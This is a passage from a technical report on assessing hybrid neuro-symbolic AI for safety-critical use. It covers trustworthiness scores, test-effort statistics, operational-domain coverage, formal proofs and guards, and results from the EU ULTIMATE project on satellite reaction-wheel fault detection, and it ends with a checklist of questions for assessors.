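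The paper's lead author works at Thales, and it contains the same caution as the company's engineering guide, that strictly speaking nobody can measure trustworthiness. The attributes of trustworthiness also have no common unit, so converting them to a common scale takes judgement. Suppose the engineers used accuracy on wrongly set valves as the score. A network that misses 1 in 400 would get 0.9975, and one that misses 1 in 40 would get 0.975. The scores are almost equal, although the second network misses ten times as many.

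Averaging adds a further problem, as two invented sets of scores show:

| Attribute | Weight | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Robustness | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Explainability | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Quality of data and knowledge | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Independence of the guard | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.80** | **0.81** |

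System Q wins, although its guard takes every reading from the same sensor as the network and one fault can defeat both.

Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum treats the attributes as independent, and suggest the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every group of attributes as well as to each single attribute. The calculation starts with the lowest score and adds each rise to the next score, multiplied by the weight of the group that reaches the higher level. In system Q, one attribute scores 0 and the other four score 0.95. If the stakeholders decide that those four are worth only 0.2 without an independent guard, Q scores 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, while P keeps its 0.80. This corrects the ranking, but five attributes form 30 groups, counting single attributes, and somebody has to choose a defensible weight for each. The paper describes the aggregation step as work in progress.

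Scores can help a buyer choose between designs that already meet every requirement, but approval should not depend on them, because a high score for explainability cannot make up for a missing guard. In an assurance case, system Q fails because nothing supports the claim about the guard.

Neuro-symbolic systems also lack established indicators of trustworthiness. In *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Agiollo and Omicini adapt the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI to these systems. Several requirements become comparisons, such as how much more transparent or economical the hybrid is than its neural part alone. Data governance also covers the quality of the rules, and robustness covers whether the rules stabilise the network or the network makes the rules unreliable. Agiollo and Omicini point out that such requirements set no target levels, and that the few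 existing metrics measure properties such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency.

Fidelity, an important property of rules extracted from a trained network, is how closely they reproduce the network's behaviour. If extracted rules agree with the image network on 970 of 1,000 pictures, their fidelity is 97 percent, even if many of the outputs they agree on are wrong. Comparing the hybrid with its network alone is more useful to an assessor, because it can show that the coupling doesn't justify its added complexity. But a hybrid can outperform its network in every such comparison and still miss its safety target.

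### How much testing a target demands

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This drops to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most

3/n

To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test has to be longer:

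| What the engineers test | Permitted failures | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, on wrongly set valves | 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Corrected prediction, near the limit | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Check of the flow reading, with a wrong reading | 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Complete function, on ordinary requests | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

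At 50 requests a year, the last row would take 600 years. The first three rows need only 3,000 trials in total because testers can create the dangerous situations instead of waiting for them, but the result then depends on estimates of how often those situations arise. To show that valves are wrongly set in at most 1 of 50 requests, the plant would need about 150 requests, or three years, without a wrong setting.

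Each of the three bounds also has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all three hold is only 85 percent. To reach 95 percent overall, the engineers have to replace the 3 in the formula with about 4.1, which raises the total from 3,000 trials to 4,100, before accounting for any uncertainty in the estimates.

A network that only just meets its target will probably fail the test. If the image network misses 1 in 800 wrongly set valves, it is twice as good as it needs to be, but has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 1,200 pictures without a miss. At 1 in 4,000, the chance is 74 percent. The engineers should fix the length of the test and the permitted number of failures beforehand. If they can keep adding pictures until the result looks good, the test no longer gives 95 percent confidence.

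All these figures assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the right mix of situations, so 1,200 video frames of one badly set valve count as little more than one trial.

#### What proofs and guards can save

A proof can completely replace sampling when engineers can state the whole property, as they can for the 27 rule combinations and the 5 °C limit on the correction.

For image networks, proofs replace less of the testing. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* describes a method that groups similar data points with the same label, then uses a verification program to find how far an input can move from the centre of each group before the output changes. This gives a set of "safe regions". Each proof covers infinitely many inputs, but they all resemble examples the engineers already have, so the engineers still have to test just as many different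 valves, lenses and lighting conditions.

An independent guard can greatly reduce the testing effort. If it misses only 1 in 100 of the network's errors, a combined target of 1 in 100,000 allows the network 1 error in 1,000 demands. Demonstrating this takes 3,000 trials for the network and 300 for the guard. If a tenth of the network's errors also make the guard fail, the network needs about 33,000 trials, by the calculation in the section on limiting behaviour in operation. The engineers also need evidence for the one-tenth figure, and a good network produces few errors to examine.

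### Measuring what the tests covered

The number of trials says little about where in the operational design domain (ODD) they lie. EASA wants test data to cover the whole ODD but does not prescribe a way to show this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, propose one in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They divide each parameter into intervals, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and count how many of the rest contain at least one test case:

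coverage = combinations with a test case / all remaining combinations

They tried this on VerticalCAS, the simplified vertical collision-avoidance system called VCAS earlier. Dividing its five parameters gave 55.3 million combinations. They ignored the previous advice and assumed that the other aircraft flies level, which left 192,000. Next they removed encounters in which the altitude gap is too large to close in the time left. The threshold for a near collision is 100 feet, and an aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 53.3 feet per second. So 10 seconds before the closest approach, only gaps up to 100 + 10 × 53.3 = 633 feet matter. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations.

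The database held 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62 percent. Those simulations were not designed for coverage, so the figure does not indicate how well VerticalCAS works. It does show that a large number of test cases can give a misleading impression of coverage. The program also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

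Stefani and colleagues state that the reduction from 192,000 combinations preserves every one relevant to safety. That is doubtful for aircraft moving apart, because wrong advice, which the test is supposed to find, could turn one back towards the other. An earlier, much larger reduction also limits the claim to intruders in level flight. An assessor should therefore ask for the reason behind every exclusion as well as the final percentage.

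They call coverage necessary but not sufficient, since a test case in a combination shows only that somebody tried it. By the formula for test effort, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the failure rate in a combination is still 95 percent after one successful trial there.

For the hypothetical correction network, steps of 0.5 kilograms per second and 5 °C divide the ODD into 6 × 7 = 42 combinations of flow and inlet temperature. Four of them break the rule that the flow must be at least 4 kilograms per second when the inlet temperature is above 35 °C, which leaves 38. Five hundred records with flows between 5 and 5.5 kilograms per second and inlet temperatures between 15 and 25 °C would cover 2 of the 38.

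### ULTIMATE, a European trial of hybrid AI

ULTIMATE, an EU research project, tried to develop and assess hybrids for industrial use. It ran from October 2022 to September 2025, according to slides by Quintano of Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre. Łukasiewicz-PIAP's *ULTIMATE Project* describes three stages: building hybrids that respect physical constraints, developing tools to explain and validate them, and using them in robotics and on satellites.

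#### Reaction wheels

The satellite work has the best published evidence. A reaction wheel is a motor-driven disc, and when the motor speeds it up, the satellite turns the other way. Worn bearings can end a mission, and friction usually changes before a failure. AI4Europe's *ULTIMATE* explains that Thales Alenia Space wanted to add early warnings to satellites' existing fault detection.

Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels*, start from a simple friction model:

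friction = dry friction × direction of spin + viscous coefficient × speed + noise

Dry friction can jump even in a healthy wheel, such as when oil collects in the bearing. The program finds the jumps, estimates the coefficients between jumps, and infers which mechanism most probably caused each one. A support vector machine, a small trained classifier, then tests for each of four anomalies.

On simulated data from Thales Alenia Space, the program detected three of the four anomalies in about 95 percent of cases and the fourth in every case, with fewer than 3 percent false alarms. It usually took about a tenth of a second on a laptop, though one stage could take up to 3 seconds. In 14 percent of the cases with one kind of jump anomaly, it also reported the other kind.

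Whether a 3 percent false-alarm rate is low enough depends on how rare faults are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 checks involve a faulty wheel. The program would find nearly all 10 but could raise up to 300 false alarms, so operators would need a second check before acting. The published test includes neither a second check nor data from orbit.

Another version of the program uses two neural networks, each with one layer of 10 neurons, for two of the four anomalies, and thresholds for the other two. It also assigns one of three levels of urgency. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, report that it detected 99.6 percent of anomalous cases. But it classified 6.7 percent of the mildest cases of anomaly A as healthy wheels, and assigned too low an urgency to 14.4 percent of the most urgent cases of anomaly D.

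#### What the satellite proofs cover

Longuet and colleagues wanted to prove that small disturbances in the measurements would not change the classification. They could not prove this for the whole program because they knew of no tool that could analyse its data processing. They therefore disturbed each recording ten times, processed the results, and drew an envelope around the resulting histograms of friction changes. Marabou, a verification program, then either proved that the network gives the same answer for everything inside the envelope or found a counterexample.

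Marabou's proofs are complete for such small networks, but the envelope is an estimate, and a real disturbance could produce a histogram outside it. The proof therefore supports a claim about the network, but the claim about the whole program still depends on sampling.

Removing up to half of the data changed little for most classes. But scaling the measurements by more than 2 percent strongly affected the assigned class, and it made the networks more likely to miss an anomaly than to raise a false alarm. The networks were quite robust to scaling when judged only on whether they still detected the anomaly, ignoring urgency. Scaling errors can also arise in the physical part, because the program calculates friction from the motor current with a fixed constant. At a steady speed, a 2 percent error in that constant would scale the friction by 2 percent.

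Longuet and colleagues also looked for conditions that guarantee an answer for every histogram meeting them. They found such conditions for the absence of anomaly C and for its lowest and highest urgency, but not for its middle urgency or for any class of anomaly D. The conditions for the lowest urgency left out 11 percent of the correctly classified histograms in that class.

This is in tension with a common argument for hybrids. AIODP's *Trustworthy AI Cluster* (2025), from ULTIMATE and three related projects, lists the use of formal methods on symbolic knowledge as an advantage of hybrid AI. In the satellite program, the neural networks were small enough to verify, but the physics-based processing was hard to verify formally. Its designers had not planned for formal verification. A team that wants such proofs has to choose a language and calculations that suit them for the non-learned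 part from the start.

#### Robots

The evidence on the robots is thin. *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, published on CORDIS, the EU's site for research results, describes two systems. One combines deep learning with symbolic knowledge to reason about dangers in spaces shared by people and robots. The other coordinates robots that sort and fetch objects, combining deep learning with Markov decision processes, which model decisions with partly random outcomes. As of March 2024, nobody had yet evaluated the first versions.

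CORDIS's *mUlti-Level Trustworthiness to IMprove the Adoption of hybrid arTificial intelligencE* lists the project's results, including several papers on the robots and a report on assessing hybrid AI. The report's description mentions hardware and software testing, a statistical estimate of the AI component's effect, verification of control components and an ethical assessment. The list also includes a requirement to protect workers' privacy and their freedom to refuse, because one demonstrator tracks them precisely. For ethical assessment, the projects' joint statement proposes questionnaires for customers, developers and testers.

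Neither CORDIS page gives results for the robots, such as how often the safety reasoning missed a person or stopped a robot needlessly, or whether the coordination beat a conventional method. There is also no information on either page about whether any factory achieved the 30 percent cut in downtime that AI4Europe lists among the expected benefits. ULTIMATE therefore supports a claim about fault detection in simulated reaction wheels, but the public pages offer no basis for a similar claim about robots working near people.

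### Questions for the assessor

The first questions take an hour or two and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What may the system decide, and for which uses is it not approved?
2. Is the release that the plant will install exactly the one the engineers tested, including its rules and parameters?
3. How could the top claim be false even if all the narrower claims were true? The assessor should look for missing causes before reading the engineers' own list.
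4. Who checked the knowledge against the real plant, and when?
5. Did anyone test the predicates themselves, on labels that do not come from the final decisions?
6. How many independent trials support each number, and did the engineers set the pass mark beforehand?
7. Which parts of the ODD have no tests, and why did the engineers exclude the rest?
8. What do the learned function and the guard share?
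9. Does the fallback work from the situations in which the guard will call on it?
10. Who can withdraw the approval, and which measurements would lead them to do so?

Some answers should stop approval, whatever the quality of the other evidence:

- The installed release differs from the tested one, and nobody has analysed the effect.
- Any combination of rule conditions leads to a dangerous permission.
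- A known reasoning shortcut affects a predicate that a safety decision uses.
- The engineers tuned the network or the rules on the final test data and have no fresh data.
- One plausible fault or attack defeats both the learned function and the guard, and nothing else prevents the harm.
- The guard acts too late, or the fallback is itself dangerous.
- A number in the case meets its target only as an average, while a dangerous class of situations misses it.

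Other gaps require a restriction on the system's use. If the engineers have no pictures of the valves at night, the assessor can approve restarts during the day, provided that the system automatically refuses requests at night. A restriction stated only in the manual would leave that decision to an operator who may be under pressure to restart the plant.
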